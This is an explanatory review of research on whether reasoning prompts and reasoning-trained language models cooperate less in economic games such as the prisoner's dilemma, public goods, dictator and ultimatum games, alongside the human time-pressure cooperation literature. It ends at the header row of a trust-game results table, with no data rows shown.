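# How chain-of-thought and reasoning training affect language models' cooperation in games

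## The games, the models and the question

Language models are computer programs that learn to produce text by predicting what comes next in a very large body of writing. Companies first offered them as tools for answering questions and drafting text. Many now also run as agents, which take actions, see the results and adjust. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that assist a person from agents that interact with one another. In both roles, a model can face a choice that would benefit it, or the person it acts for, but leave somebody else worse off.

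Researchers study cooperation using economic games, which are short decision problems with exact payoffs in points or money. Psychologists and economists have run these games with people for decades, and language models can play them too because the rules fit in a paragraph of text. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), models cooperated less in several such games when they reasoned before choosing. Later results are more mixed, and interpreting them requires some knowledge of the games, of what "reasoning" means for a model, and of an older debate about human cooperation.

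### Social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, each player gains by defecting, or choosing the selfish option, but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. The best-known example is the two-player prisoner's dilemma. In the version that Li and Shirado used, each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or gives them all to the other player, who receives double. If both give, each ends with 200 points. If both keep, each ends with 100. If only one gives, the giver ends with nothing and the keeper with 300.

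If the partner gives, a player earns 300 points by keeping and 200 by giving. If the partner keeps, the player earns 100 by keeping and 0 by giving. Keeping earns 100 points more either way, so it is a dominant strategy, an action that earns a player more than any alternative whatever the others do. But if both players keep, they get 100 each, when they could have had 200 each by giving.

The public goods game carries the same conflict into a group. Each player receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and splits it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. Each player's payoff is

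payoff = endowment kept + multiplier × total contributions / group size

The usual version has four players and a multiplier of two. If all four contribute everything, the pot holds 4 endowments, doubles to 8, and pays each player 2. If three contribute and one keeps, the pot holds 3, doubles to 6, and pays everyone 1.5; the keeper also still has the original endowment and so ends with 2.5. If nobody contributes, each player has the 1 endowment they started with. Here are all the cases for a single player, in endowments:

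| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

In every row, a player earns half an endowment more by keeping than by contributing. A contributed endowment doubles in the pot, but the giver gets back only a quarter of the result, or 2/4 = 0.5 of an endowment. In general, contributing loses money for the giver when the multiplier is smaller than the group size and makes the group richer when the multiplier is larger than 1, so any multiplier between 1 and the group size produces a dilemma. A player who keeps while others contribute is free-riding.

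Everybody keeping is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone, and it is the only one in this game. All four players do better if everybody contributes, but that is not an equilibrium, because any one of them could switch to keeping and get 2.5 instead of 2.

"Cooperation rate" means different things in different studies because players are given different choices. Li and Shirado's models could contribute only all 100 points or none, so their cooperation rate is the share of trials in which a model contributed. People in laboratory games usually choose how much to contribute, and the human figures further on are the average percentages of the endowment that people contributed.

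This reasoning assumes a one-shot game, played only once. In a repeated game, players can respond to earlier rounds, and defection is no longer dominant. Suppose that each round of the earlier prisoner's dilemma is followed by another with probability p, and that both players give until the other one keeps, then keep for good. A player who always gives earns 200 a round, or 200/(1 − p) in expectation. A player who defects at once earns 300 and then 100 in each later round, or 300 + 100p/(1 − p) in expectation. Giving does at least as well when p is one half or more. A purely selfish player therefore has reason to cooperate if the game is likely enough to continue.

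If players know which round is last, they have no future cooperation to protect in that round. The same reasoning then applies to the round before it, and so on back to the first. Partly for that reason, Li and Shirado did not tell the models how many rounds their repeated game had. Their one-shot prompts also include a statement that future interaction is uncertain. Keeping is the dominant choice within the round, but a player who suspects that there will be more rounds could contribute without making a reasoning error.

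### Other games in the literature

Several other games recur in the research on models. Some are not social dilemmas at all, which makes them useful as comparisons.

- In the dictator game one player divides a sum, say 100 points, with a partner who has no say. Nothing multiplies the gift, so it measures plain generosity.
- The ultimatum game gives the partner a veto. One player proposes a split, and if the other rejects it both get nothing. A responder who cares only about points accepts any positive offer, so a high minimum shows a willingness to pay in order to punish an unfair proposer.
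- In second-party punishment a player who has been cheated can pay to reduce the cheater's points, and in third-party punishment a bystander can do it. Li and Shirado charged 6 points to remove 30.
- The trust game has two steps. The first player sends some money, which the experimenter multiplies, usually by three, and the second player decides how much to send back. Sending measures trust, and returning measures trustworthiness.
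- In a stag hunt two players can hunt a stag together or a hare alone. Say the stag pays each of them 3 if both go for it and 0 to anyone who goes alone, while a hare always pays 2. Both hunting the stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares. The difficulty is confidence in the other player, since nobody gains by betraying a partner who cooperates.
- In a harmony game cooperation is itself the dominant strategy. A four-player public goods game with a multiplier of 6 is one, because each endowment contributed returns 1.5 to the giver.

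A model that defects in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates in a harmony game may just be following the payoffs. If it defects in both, the payoffs don't explain its choices, and it may be misreading the rules or tending to distrust the other player.

### What it means for a model to reason

A language model writes one token, or small piece of text, at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. A model that must answer "Option A" or "Option B" immediately chooses based only on the question. If it first writes out each option's payoff, that can change its answer, because those sentences become part of the text the choice depends on.

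Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write intermediate steps before it answers. Li and Shirado asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a set number of reasoning steps, followed by a conclusion. In one five-step trial, the model stated its objective, worked through the consequences of cooperating and of defecting, compared the two, and ended by considering uncertainty and its own interest. In reflection, the model instead reviews its first answer. The researchers left the first choice in the conversation and added, "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." Such prompts are not neutral. This one directs the model to consider outcomes, and a request to answer again may suggest that the first answer was wrong.

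Neither technique alters the model, but developers train reasoning models to reason at length before they answer. The usual method is reinforcement learning. In its basic form, developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code with tests, and let it make many attempts at each. An attempt that ends in the right answer earns a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make similar text more likely. Over many repetitions, the model comes to write longer reasoning traces, the text it produces before its decision, in which it tries an approach, checks it and abandons it if it fails. Early examples were OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

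The same models have often also been trained with another kind of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that human raters prefer and pushes a model towards being helpful and agreeable. Li and Shirado suggest that this earlier training may explain a model's prosocial default, its tendency to choose the generous option when it answers at once, but they did not test this.

The distinction between reasoning and non-reasoning models is not always clear. GPT-4o sometimes writes out steps without being asked, but Li and Shirado count it as non-reasoning because its developers did not design it for complex reasoning when it answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet answers directly unless the user turns on "extended thinking" and sets a budget for it. Li and Shirado set the budget to 6,144 tokens. A setting that controls how much a reasoning model reasons before it answers is called reasoning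 effort. Other developers offer a choice of levels, such as low, medium and high. These settings let researchers change the amount of reasoning while keeping the model the same, though a budget is only an upper limit and the model may use much less.

### Fast and slow cooperation in people

The question about models comes from research on people. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed*, Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) asked whether people are selfish by impulse and cooperate only through self-control, or cooperate by impulse and turn selfish when they think it over. They ran ten studies with economic games. In the public goods games, each participant joined three strangers, received 40 units of money and decided how much to contribute to a pot that was doubled and split equally, as above. People who decided faster contributed more.

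That correlation alone proves little, because speed need not be a sign of intuition. People with a strong preference decide quickly whichever option they prefer. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* criticizes inferring the type of thinking from how long a decision took. Two of the ten studies therefore controlled how long participants took to decide. In one, a laboratory study of students, some had to decide within 10 seconds and others had to wait at least 10 seconds. Among those who kept to their time constraint, the hurried group contributed 15.31 percentage points more of their endowment than the group that had to wait.

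However, the analysis left out about half of the people under time pressure because they had missed the deadline. If slow deciders tend to be less generous, dropping them makes the hurried group look more generous even if the time pressure had no effect. An intent-to-treat analysis guards against this by comparing everyone by their randomly assigned condition, whether or not they complied. In the student experiment, that analysis gives 49.4% against 40.8%, a gap of 8.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.84 to 19.00.

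In *Registered Replication Report*, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) repeated the student experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 participants. Each participant had $4. The instructions explained that if everyone contributed, each would earn $8, while someone who kept the money when everyone else contributed would earn $10 and leave the others with $6 each. Every laboratory registered its plan in advance, and Rand advised on the protocol. Across all participants, time pressure changed contributions by −0.37 percentage points, with an interval from −2.60 to 1.86. Among compliant participants only, the difference was 10.37 points in the direction of the original claim.

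In the Hungarian laboratory, excluding participants who broke the time limits raised the apparent effect of time pressure from 5.5 to 15.6 percentage points. The 101 participants under time pressure contributed 85.7% on average, and the 20 of them who met the deadline contributed 96.2%. The forced-delay group's average hardly changed (80.2% before the exclusion, 80.6% after), because nearly everybody manages to wait ten seconds. Across all the laboratories, only 34.1% of the hurried participants met the deadline, while 92.5% of the delayed ones waited as instructed. Bouwmeester and colleagues concluded that the pattern fits selection bias and no causal effect. They also found that more than a third of the participants could not correctly answer questions about the payoffs, so some apparent generosity may be confusion, although leaving those people out did not bring the effect back.

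Rand (2017), in *Reflections on the Time-Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report*, accepted that the new data were ambiguous about cause but did not give up the idea. He pointed out that so few people complied that the data still allow a true effect of up to 5.45 points. He also suspected the on-screen timers, which he had proposed himself, because they showed late participants that they had failed and may have made them choose carelessly. When he controlled for the personal characteristics the laboratories had recorded, such as trust and experience with similar games, the difference among compliant participants stayed at 11.8 points. This last argument is his best, but it covers only the recorded traits, and he designed the analysis after seeing the results.

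Besides putting people under time pressure, experimenters make them rely on intuition by loading their memory, tiring out their self-control beforehand, or telling them to go with their feelings. Rand's 2016 meta-analysis of 51 studies with 15,850 participants found that intuition increased cooperation in games where defection always pays more. Most of this effect came from the other methods, since time pressure had an effect of only 1.3 points when he included all participants.

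Later reviewers examined those other methods more closely. *The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited*, by Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, gathered 82 experiments with 29,087 participants. The published version (2020) reported a much weaker overall effect than earlier reviews had, and no discernible effect once six experiments that prompted people to rely on emotion over reason were excluded. Telling people to trust their emotions may also hint at the answer the experimenter hopes for, so those six experiments are a doubtful basis for the whole hypothesis. *Altruism, fast and slow* (2020) combined a meta-analysis with a new experiment and found no overall effect of intuition on giving in dictator games.

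There is also evidence that time pressure reduces cooperation. The ten-second limit began only after people had read the instructions at their own pace, so they could have already decided what to do. In *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, Capraro and Cococcioni (2016) put the limit on the instruction screen of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation fell.

On this evidence, the claim that thinking makes people less generous is doubtful, and time-pressure studies hardly support it. The theory behind the claim still makes a prediction that carries over to models. Rand (2017), in *Social dilemma cooperation (unlike Dictator Game giving) is intuitive for men*, argues that intuition favours whatever behaviour usually benefits a person in daily life, which for many people is cooperation, and that deliberation adapts this habit to the situation. Deliberation should therefore reduce cooperation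 in one-shot games with strangers, where cooperating is never in a player's own interest, but not in games where it is.

Experiments on language models avoid some of the problems in the human studies. No model misses a deadline, because the experimenter decides whether it reasons before choosing, and can run the same prompt a hundred times with reasoning and a hundred times without. Compliance can still be a problem, however. When GPT-4o wrote the wrong number of reasoning steps, Li and Shirado prompted it again until the count was right. If the discarded answers also differed in what they chose, this is a mild version of excluding people who missed the deadline. Comparisons between a non-reasoning model and a reasoning model from the same company also lack random assignment, since they compare two different models.

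## Comparing one-shot choices with and without reasoning

Li and Shirado measured the effect of reasoning on one-shot choices by prompting a single non-reasoning model to write out reasoning steps and by comparing non-reasoning models with reasoning models from the same developers.

### Prompting GPT-4o to reason

In the first experiment, models played the public goods game, choosing between contributing all 100 points (Option A) and keeping them (Option B). The prompt explained the rules but gave no goal, such as maximizing the model's own earnings or benefiting the group. It also left the arithmetic to the model, so a model answering immediately had to choose without first writing out that contributing 100 points returns only 50 to the contributor.

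Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different choices. Li and Shirado therefore ran 100 trials in each condition and counted the contributions.

In the chain-of-thought conditions, the researchers fixed the number of reasoning steps, and GPT-4o generated their content. In the last step of the five-step trial described earlier, GPT-4o introduced the aim of maximizing self-interest, which was not in the prompt.

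Without the extra reasoning steps, GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials. The rate fell to the high thirties with five or six steps and to 33% with 15 steps. The difference between 96% and 33% was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

Nearly all of the fall in cooperation had happened by the fifth or sixth step. More than doubling the number of steps after that, which Li and Shirado use as a rough measure of how much the model deliberates, changed little. One plausible reason is that a few steps are enough to write down the payoffs of contributing and keeping, and later steps repeat the earlier ones, but the experiment doesn't test this.

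Li and Shirado report that the reflection prompt lowered the cooperation rate by 57.7%. With 100 trials, every rate is a whole percentage, so 57.7% must be a relative decline, which leaves about 41% of trials with a contribution. They did not test simply asking the question again, so it's unclear how much of the change came from reconsidering the outcomes and how much from the hint that the first answer was wrong.

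The answer format probably did not cause most of the fall in cooperation under chain-of-thought prompting. According to an earlier preprint by Li and Shirado, only that condition required a structured answer, while the models otherwise replied in plain text. A change of format can affect what a model chooses, so it could have caused some of the fall. But reflection produced a fall of about the same size with plain-text replies.

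### Five pairs of models

The second experiment compared five non-reasoning models with reasoning counterparts from the same developers. Li and Shirado again had each model play each game 100 times, using the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, and four games that measure generosity and punishment. The reasoning models took longer to choose. In the preprint, o1 took 25.89 seconds to respond on average, and GPT-4o took 1.85 seconds.

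The table gives the number of trials out of 100 in which each model cooperated, from the published paper. The preprint has the same figures for the first four pairs but does not include the Qwen pair.

| Without reasoning | With reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, without | Prisoner's dilemma, with | Public goods, without | Public goods, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
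| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |
| Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-30B, extended thinking | 100 | 0 | 64 | 0 |

Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning models consistently cooperate less because cooperation fell in all ten comparisons. The size of the drop varies widely. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is 79 points for OpenAI's pair, 93 for Google's and 100 for Qwen's, but 4 for Claude's and 3 for DeepSeek's. The average is 56 points, and every pair is more than 20 points away from it.

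Seven of the ten non-reasoning cooperation rates are 95% or higher. Rates that high can hardly rise, so a change that only made answers more erratic would lower them. Erratic answers can't explain the large falls, however, because a model choosing at random would cooperate about half the time. o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Qwen3-30B with extended thinking switched to keeping their points, cooperating in at most 20 of 100 trials.

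Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the exception, cooperating 100 times without extended thinking and 96 times with it. Li and Shirado's test gives a p-value just under 0.05 for this difference, but that test is unreliable when nearly all the answers are the same. Fisher's exact test, which suits such lopsided counts, gives about 0.12 on the same data and about 0.065 for the public goods game, where Claude went from 99 to 93. Extended thinking may have lowered Claude's cooperation slightly or had no effect.

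Claude and Qwen also give the cleanest comparisons in the table, because the researchers turned reasoning on or off within each model. With reasoning on, cooperation fell by 4 points in Claude and 100 points in Qwen. So whether reasoning removes a strongly cooperative default depends on the model.

DeepSeek-V3 has the opposite problem to Claude, because it cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. R1 could hardly cooperate less, so the 3-point difference doesn't show whether reasoning would have made a cooperative DeepSeek model defect. The public goods game is a little more informative, since V3 contributed 23 times and R1 never did. V3 also shows that a model can defect without a trained reasoning stage, though it may still have reasoned in its answer, because the prompt did not forbid an explanation before the choice.

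The design also has a flaw, which Li and Shirado acknowledge. The cooperative choice was always Option A, and language models sometimes favour an option because of its position in a list. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A at least 96 times out of 100 in all four games that offered two options, including the punishment games, so the option's position could partly explain the model's cooperation. This concern applies less to GPT-4o, which rejected Option A 87 times in one of the punishment games. Randomizing the order of the options would show whether position affected the choices.

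### Newer models that defect either way

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied ways of changing a game's rules so that cooperating is in players' interest. They first tested models on the unchanged one-shot games as a baseline, and the results look very different from GPT-4o's 95 and 96.

Their prisoner's dilemma uses Li and Shirado's payoffs divided by 100. Their public goods game has three players and a multiplier of 1.5, so a player gets back half of what they contribute, as in Li and Shirado's game.

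The other two games take more steps to solve. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players receive that many points. If they differ, both receive the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Two players who both name 5 get 5 each, but either could get 6 by naming 4. Either player can keep gaining by going one lower in this way until both name 2. In this version of the trust game, both players decide at the same time. The second player always earns more by keeping the returns on an investment than by sharing them, so a first player who works this out will not invest.

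Tewolde and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Flash both at medium effort and with reasoning off, and two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. They told every model to maximize its own points. The models played each other in every combination, with three repeats of each.

All the recent models except GPT-4o defected in all four games, in most cases 100% of the time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its points about 80% of the time.

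The payoffs fit this description. A player that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma earns 1 point per game, plus 2 more whenever its partner cooperates. If it meets each of the six models in turn, including a copy of itself, five always defect and GPT-4o cooperates half the time, so it averages 1 + 2 × 1/6 × 1/2, or about 1.17 points. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.167. GPT-4o earned the least, 0.722, because the other models defected when it cooperated.

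Tewolde and colleagues conclude that modern models defect whether or not they reason. However, they used a chain-of-thought prompt with both GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which they count as a non-reasoning model. Only Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned off had to give its answer and nothing else. The finding that recent models defect without reasoning therefore depends on a single model. Its result is clear, but it is thin evidence about recent models in general.

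When the prompt told it to maximize points, the newer model Gemini 3 Flash defected even with reasoning off, so turning reasoning on could not make it defect more. Because this is another floor effect, the comparison doesn't contradict the idea that reasoning pushes models towards defection.

Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models, including the non-reasoning ones, on text that earlier models wrote while reasoning. A model trained on many worked solutions might give the standard game-theory answer without working it out. They did not test this, and companies rarely publish enough about their training data for outsiders to check.

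Part of the difference between the two studies comes from how the experiments were run, not from the age of the models. Both studies tested GPT-4o on a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, but it cooperated 95% of the time in Li and Shirado's study and about half the time in Tewolde and colleagues'. In the public goods games, where contributing lowers a player's own payoff by half of the endowment in both studies, its cooperation rate fell from 96% to about 20%. Tewolde and colleagues asked it to think step by step and to maximize its points. They also gave the payoff of every outcome, or a formula for it, while Li and Shirado described only the rules. Any of these differences could have lowered the rate, and comparing the two studies doesn't show which did.

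But GPT-4o played under the same *CoopEval* prompts as the newer models, with the same stated goal, and still cooperated far more than they did. So the prompts don't explain the whole difference, and the models themselves seem to have changed between 2024 and late 2025. The *CoopEval* baseline doesn't show whether the newer models would also defect under Li and Shirado's prompt, which states no goal.

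### Choices that shape the measured rate

The two studies suggest that some of the design choices in this measurement matter as much as reasoning does.

Researchers first have to choose a game, and that choice can greatly change how cooperative a model looks. Models also differ in which game they cooperate in more. Qwen3-30B without reasoning cooperated 100 times in the prisoner's dilemma and 64 times in the public goods game, while DeepSeek-V3 cooperated 3 times in the first and 23 in the second. The stakes can matter too. In preliminary tests, o1 contributed somewhat more often when Li and Shirado gave it a larger endowment, although it still got back half of what it contributed.

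Including a game where defection is not the dominant strategy also helps. Tewolde and colleagues added a stag hunt and found that GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often failed to choose stag. A model that plays safe in a stag hunt may also defect in a prisoner's dilemma partly because it is uncertain whether its partner will cooperate, which the prisoner's dilemma alone would not reveal.

Prompts can also differ in whether they state a goal, name the game or mention future rounds, and in whether they list the payoffs or describe the rules. Stating a goal doesn't determine behaviour on its own. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) told five small open models to maximize their points, and three of them cooperated in more than 87% of rounds, though the game had 100 rounds rather than one.

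The answer format also affects the result. Li and Shirado asked models to choose an option and counted how often each was chosen. When a reply contained more than the option's name, they used GPT-4o to identify the choice. Tewolde and colleagues asked for a probability for each action, such as 70% and 30%, and then drew the action at random, because language models are poor at producing random choices on demand. But this format also lets a model hedge. GPT-4o sometimes identified defection as the dominant action and still put some probability on cooperating, to stay unpredictable. A cooperation rate of about half is weak evidence of generosity when part of it comes from this kind of hedging.

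In the condition without reasoning, a model that may write whatever it likes before choosing will sometimes reason anyway. Telling it to output only the answer, as Tewolde and colleagues told Gemini 3 Flash, makes the contrast cleaner, but the tester should still keep the full replies and check them for reasoning.

The number of trials determines how small an effect the test can detect. With 100 trials and a true cooperation rate of 50%, the measured rate will usually be within 10 points of the true rate. A hundred trials per condition are enough to detect a fall from 95% to 16%, but detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in four experiments out of five takes nearly 400. A model that never cooperates in 100 trials could still have a true cooperation rate of up to about 3%.

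Running more trials of one prompt reduces the uncertainty about that prompt, but doesn't show how the model would respond to a different description of the same game. GPT-4o's results in the two prisoner's dilemmas suggest that the description can matter a great deal. With 400 trials per condition, it is probably better to divide them among ten wordings than to use one wording for all of them, so that the tester can see whether the effect of reasoning holds when the wording changes.

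The last choice is how to treat rates near 0% or 100%, where relative changes are misleading. DeepSeek's drop from 3% to 0% in the prisoner's dilemma is a relative fall of 100%, while the drop from 95% for GPT-4o to 16% for o1 is a fall of only 83%. Differences in percentage points avoid this problem, but they make it look as if reasoning had no effect on DeepSeek, when its rate was already too low for the test to detect a drop. The safest practice is to publish the raw counts for both conditions and label a pair uninformative when the rate without reasoning is already close to zero. Such a pair should not be included in an average or counted as a failure to replicate.

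A better remedy is to change the game until the model cooperates some of the time without reasoning. In a public goods game, a tester can raise the multiplier but keep it below the group size, so that the game remains a dilemma. In a group of four, raising it from 2 to 3 reduces the net loss from contributing 100 points from 50 points to 25. Only two of the ten cooperation rates without reasoning in Li and Shirado's table lie between 5% and 95%, where a rate has substantial room to move in either direction. Both are from the public goods game, 64% for Qwen3-30B and 23% for DeepSeek-V3, and both fell to zero with reasoning.

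## Measuring generosity, fairness and trust

A prisoner's dilemma can't show whether a model defects because it puts little weight on its partner's points or because it expects the partner to defect. The dictator, ultimatum, trust and punishment games help distinguish these reasons because they differ in how the other player can respond.

### What each game isolates

The human figures in this table are rough averages from many laboratory studies.

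| Decision | A player who cares only about points | People, typically |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator gift | Gives nothing | Give about a quarter of the sum |
| Ultimatum offer | Offers the smallest amount possible | Offer 40% to 50% |
| Ultimatum response | Accepts any positive offer | Reject offers below 20% about half the time |
| Sending in the trust game | Sends nothing | Send about half |
| Returning in the trust game | Returns nothing | Return about a third of what arrives |
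| Costly punishment | Never pays | Often pay, more so when the unfairness is greater or the price lower |

*Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), a study of language models in the dictator game, treats any gift as non-strategic because the recipient can't respond. Human giving varies widely. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) uses the choices of 82 women as a human benchmark. About 30% of them gave less than a tenth of the money, and about another 30% gave at least three tenths. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes the equal split as a social norm that people feel bad about breaking, so a model that gives exactly half may be following a norm it learned from text, without weighing the recipient's interests at all.

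An ultimatum offer can be rejected, so it measures caution as well as fairness. Sending money in the trust game is both a gift and a risk. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) defines trust as voluntarily taking such a risk based on beliefs about the other player.

### Why accepting a bad offer counts as self-interest

If the proposer offers 10 points out of 100 and the responder rejects the offer, the responder loses 10 points and the proposer loses 90. In the third-party game that Li and Shirado used, a bystander who spends points to punish gets nothing back, and the victim isn't compensated. In a one-shot game, the punisher also can't benefit from better behaviour later.

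A group does better if its members punish cheaters, but each member does better by leaving the punishment to others. Li and Shirado call this a second-order social dilemma. They therefore count a model as withdrawing from cooperation when it accepts low offers and declines to punish, just as they do when it stops contributing.

But a low minimum offer need not mean selfishness. Rejecting 10 points out of 100 leaves both players with nothing, so a player who wants the highest total for both also accepts. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Google's Gemma accepted any positive offer, yet it had an estimated "guilt" parameter of about 0.54. This parameter is the value a player loses for each point by which it is ahead of the other player. A player who gives away one point loses that point but narrows the gap by 2, which is worthwhile if the parameter is above 0.5.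 So a player with Gemma's value would keep giving until the split was equal.

The link is weak in people too. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) tries to explain why people who behave selfishly in the dictator game also reject positive ultimatum offers.

### Dictator giving falls with reasoning

In a preprint, Li and Shirado gave each model 100 points and asked how many it would give to a partner who had none. Mean giving was lower with reasoning in all four comparisons (p < 0.001 for each). It fell from 50 points for GPT-4o to 42 for o1, from 47 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 30 for its Thinking version, from 49 for DeepSeek-V3 to 28 for R1, and from 41 to 32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when extended thinking was on.

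Claude's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma started at 100% and barely changed, but its dictator gifts shrank by about a fifth. DeepSeek-V3 almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so R1 could hardly cooperate less. In the dictator game, V3 gave about half and R1 gave far less. V3's defection in the prisoner's dilemma therefore can't come from a general unwillingness to give.

o1 and R1 changed in different ways that the averages don't show. o1 gave nothing in 16% of trials. If it split equally in the other 84%, its mean would be 42 points and its standard deviation 18.3, exactly the values Li and Shirado report. So o1 seems to have split equally most of the time, like GPT-4o, and occasionally kept everything. R1's standard deviation is only 4.2 points, so it gave a little over a quarter fairly consistently.

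None of the reasoning models gave close to zero, the amount predicted for a purely selfish player. R1 gave 28 points, near the human average, while the non-reasoning models gave much more than people usually do. Reasoning made the models less generous in this game, but it brought them closer to typical human behaviour in all four pairs.

### Punishment results are mixed

The ultimatum column gives the smallest offer out of 100 that a model said it would accept, averaged over trials. The punishment columns give the number of trials out of 100 in which a model paid to punish. In each cell, the result without reasoning comes first.

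| Developer | Minimum acceptable offer | Second-party punishment | Third-party punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10.0 → 6.8 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Google | 9.2 → 7.6 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek | 10.0 → 21.9 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |

With extended thinking, Claude punished less in the second-party game and more in the other two, so second-party punishment is the only measure that fell in all four families. Li and Shirado claim in the published abstract that reasoning models consistently reduce norm enforcement, but these results support only a weaker claim. In OpenAI's pair, the fall in the minimum offer was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.083). DeepSeek's minimum offer more than doubled, and R1 demanded 22 points from a partner, nearly as much as the 28 it gave in the dictator game.

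GPT-4o punished in 98% of trials when somebody else was the victim but in only 13% when it was the victim itself, although punishing cost the same in both cases. An average over the punishment games would hide this difference.

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, studied third-party punishment. An observer saw one player divide 30 points and could wipe out that player's earnings for between 0 and 9 of its own 10 points. They compared GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 with 1,017 people, and all four models punished more than people did. The odds of punishing were 11.7 times the human odds for o3-mini and 44.9 times for R1. The models' punishment jumped when the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14 and stayed high as the split became more unequal, whereas people punished more as the unfairness grew.

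The two reasoning models responded more to the price of punishing than the other two did, which brought them closer to people. GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing cost more. This pattern fits the idea that reasoning makes a model attend to its own payoff, but GPT-3.5 is much older than o3-mini, so the difference between them may have little to do with reasoning. The main experiment also asked for an emotion rating before each choice, and this question raised punishment in a follow-up, so the very high punishment rates are partly a product of the prompt.

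Punishment also counts as cooperative only if it targets players who behaved selfishly. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested models in a public goods game with a punishment stage and found that players who contributed more tended to receive more punishment. A model with 32 billion parameters punished low contributors instead. Where the misdirected punishment was strongest, it appeared in the first round, before anyone had been punished, so it was not retaliation. Li and Shirado avoid the problem because the only player their models could punish had already kept or taken points. In a group game where models can punish any player, a tester should record whom a model punishes as well as how often.

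### Turning thinking on and off

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, had several small open models play a dictator game and an ultimatum game. These included Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, and a reasoning and a non-reasoning version of Olmo 3. As dictator, a model had between $5 and $15 and could give any whole number of dollars. As ultimatum responder, it chose whether to accept each possible offer below half the total.

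The researchers were mainly interested in emotion. They either told a model to act as if it felt an emotion such as sadness, or added a pattern associated with that emotion to its internal activity while it wrote. Sadness made all the thinking models give more in the dictator game, as it does people in some experiments, but its effect on non-thinking models was less consistent. In the ultimatum game, most models rejected unfair offers more often under sadness or disgust, but the effect on the non-reasoning Olmo was weak or absent.

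Each of these effects compares an emotional condition with a neutral one in the same mode, so it doesn't measure whether thinking changes how generous a model is under a neutral prompt. In these results, thinking makes generosity easier to shift, at least with emotion. A model that gives less when it thinks under a neutral prompt might give more under a different one.

The same study also had models choose between a guaranteed sum and a gamble. Thinking models switched to the gamble at almost exactly the point where its expected value exceeded the guaranteed sum, while non-thinking models often responded only weakly to expected value. If a model hardly responds to payoffs when only its own money is at stake, its generous choices in a dictator game may partly reflect the same insensitivity.

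There is also evidence that reasoning matters less in the ultimatum game than the beliefs a prompt assigns. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) tested models including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 with assigned greedy, fair or selfless beliefs and different reasoning methods. When the analysis accounted for dependence between simulations, the effects of the beliefs mostly held, but those of the reasoning methods mostly did not.

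### Trust in a ten-round game

Ou and colleagues queried ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard through their public websites in late 2023 and early 2024. In a one-shot trust game, these earlier chatbots sent amounts similar to those people sent. They sent something even when told to be selfish, although self-interest predicts sending nothing. They differed more from people in how much they returned.

In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025) tested newer models as senders over ten rounds. In each round the model had $10 and chose how much to send, and the amount tripled on the way. The receiver was a program that returned a fixed 0%, 50% or 100% of what it got. The prompt included the number of rounds left, the average amount returned so far, a statement that the receiver stayed the same, and an instruction to be profit-maximizing, helpful or risk-seeking.

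Li and colleagues scored each model by its final earnings as a fraction of the most it could have earned. A sender that never sends anything ends with $100. Each dollar sent to the 50% receiver adds 50 cents, and each dollar sent to the 100% receiver adds $2, so the scores can be converted into the average amount sent. These are the average totals sent, out of a possible $100, by models told to maximize profit, accurate to about $2.

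| Model | Receiver returns 0% | Returns 50% | Returns 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
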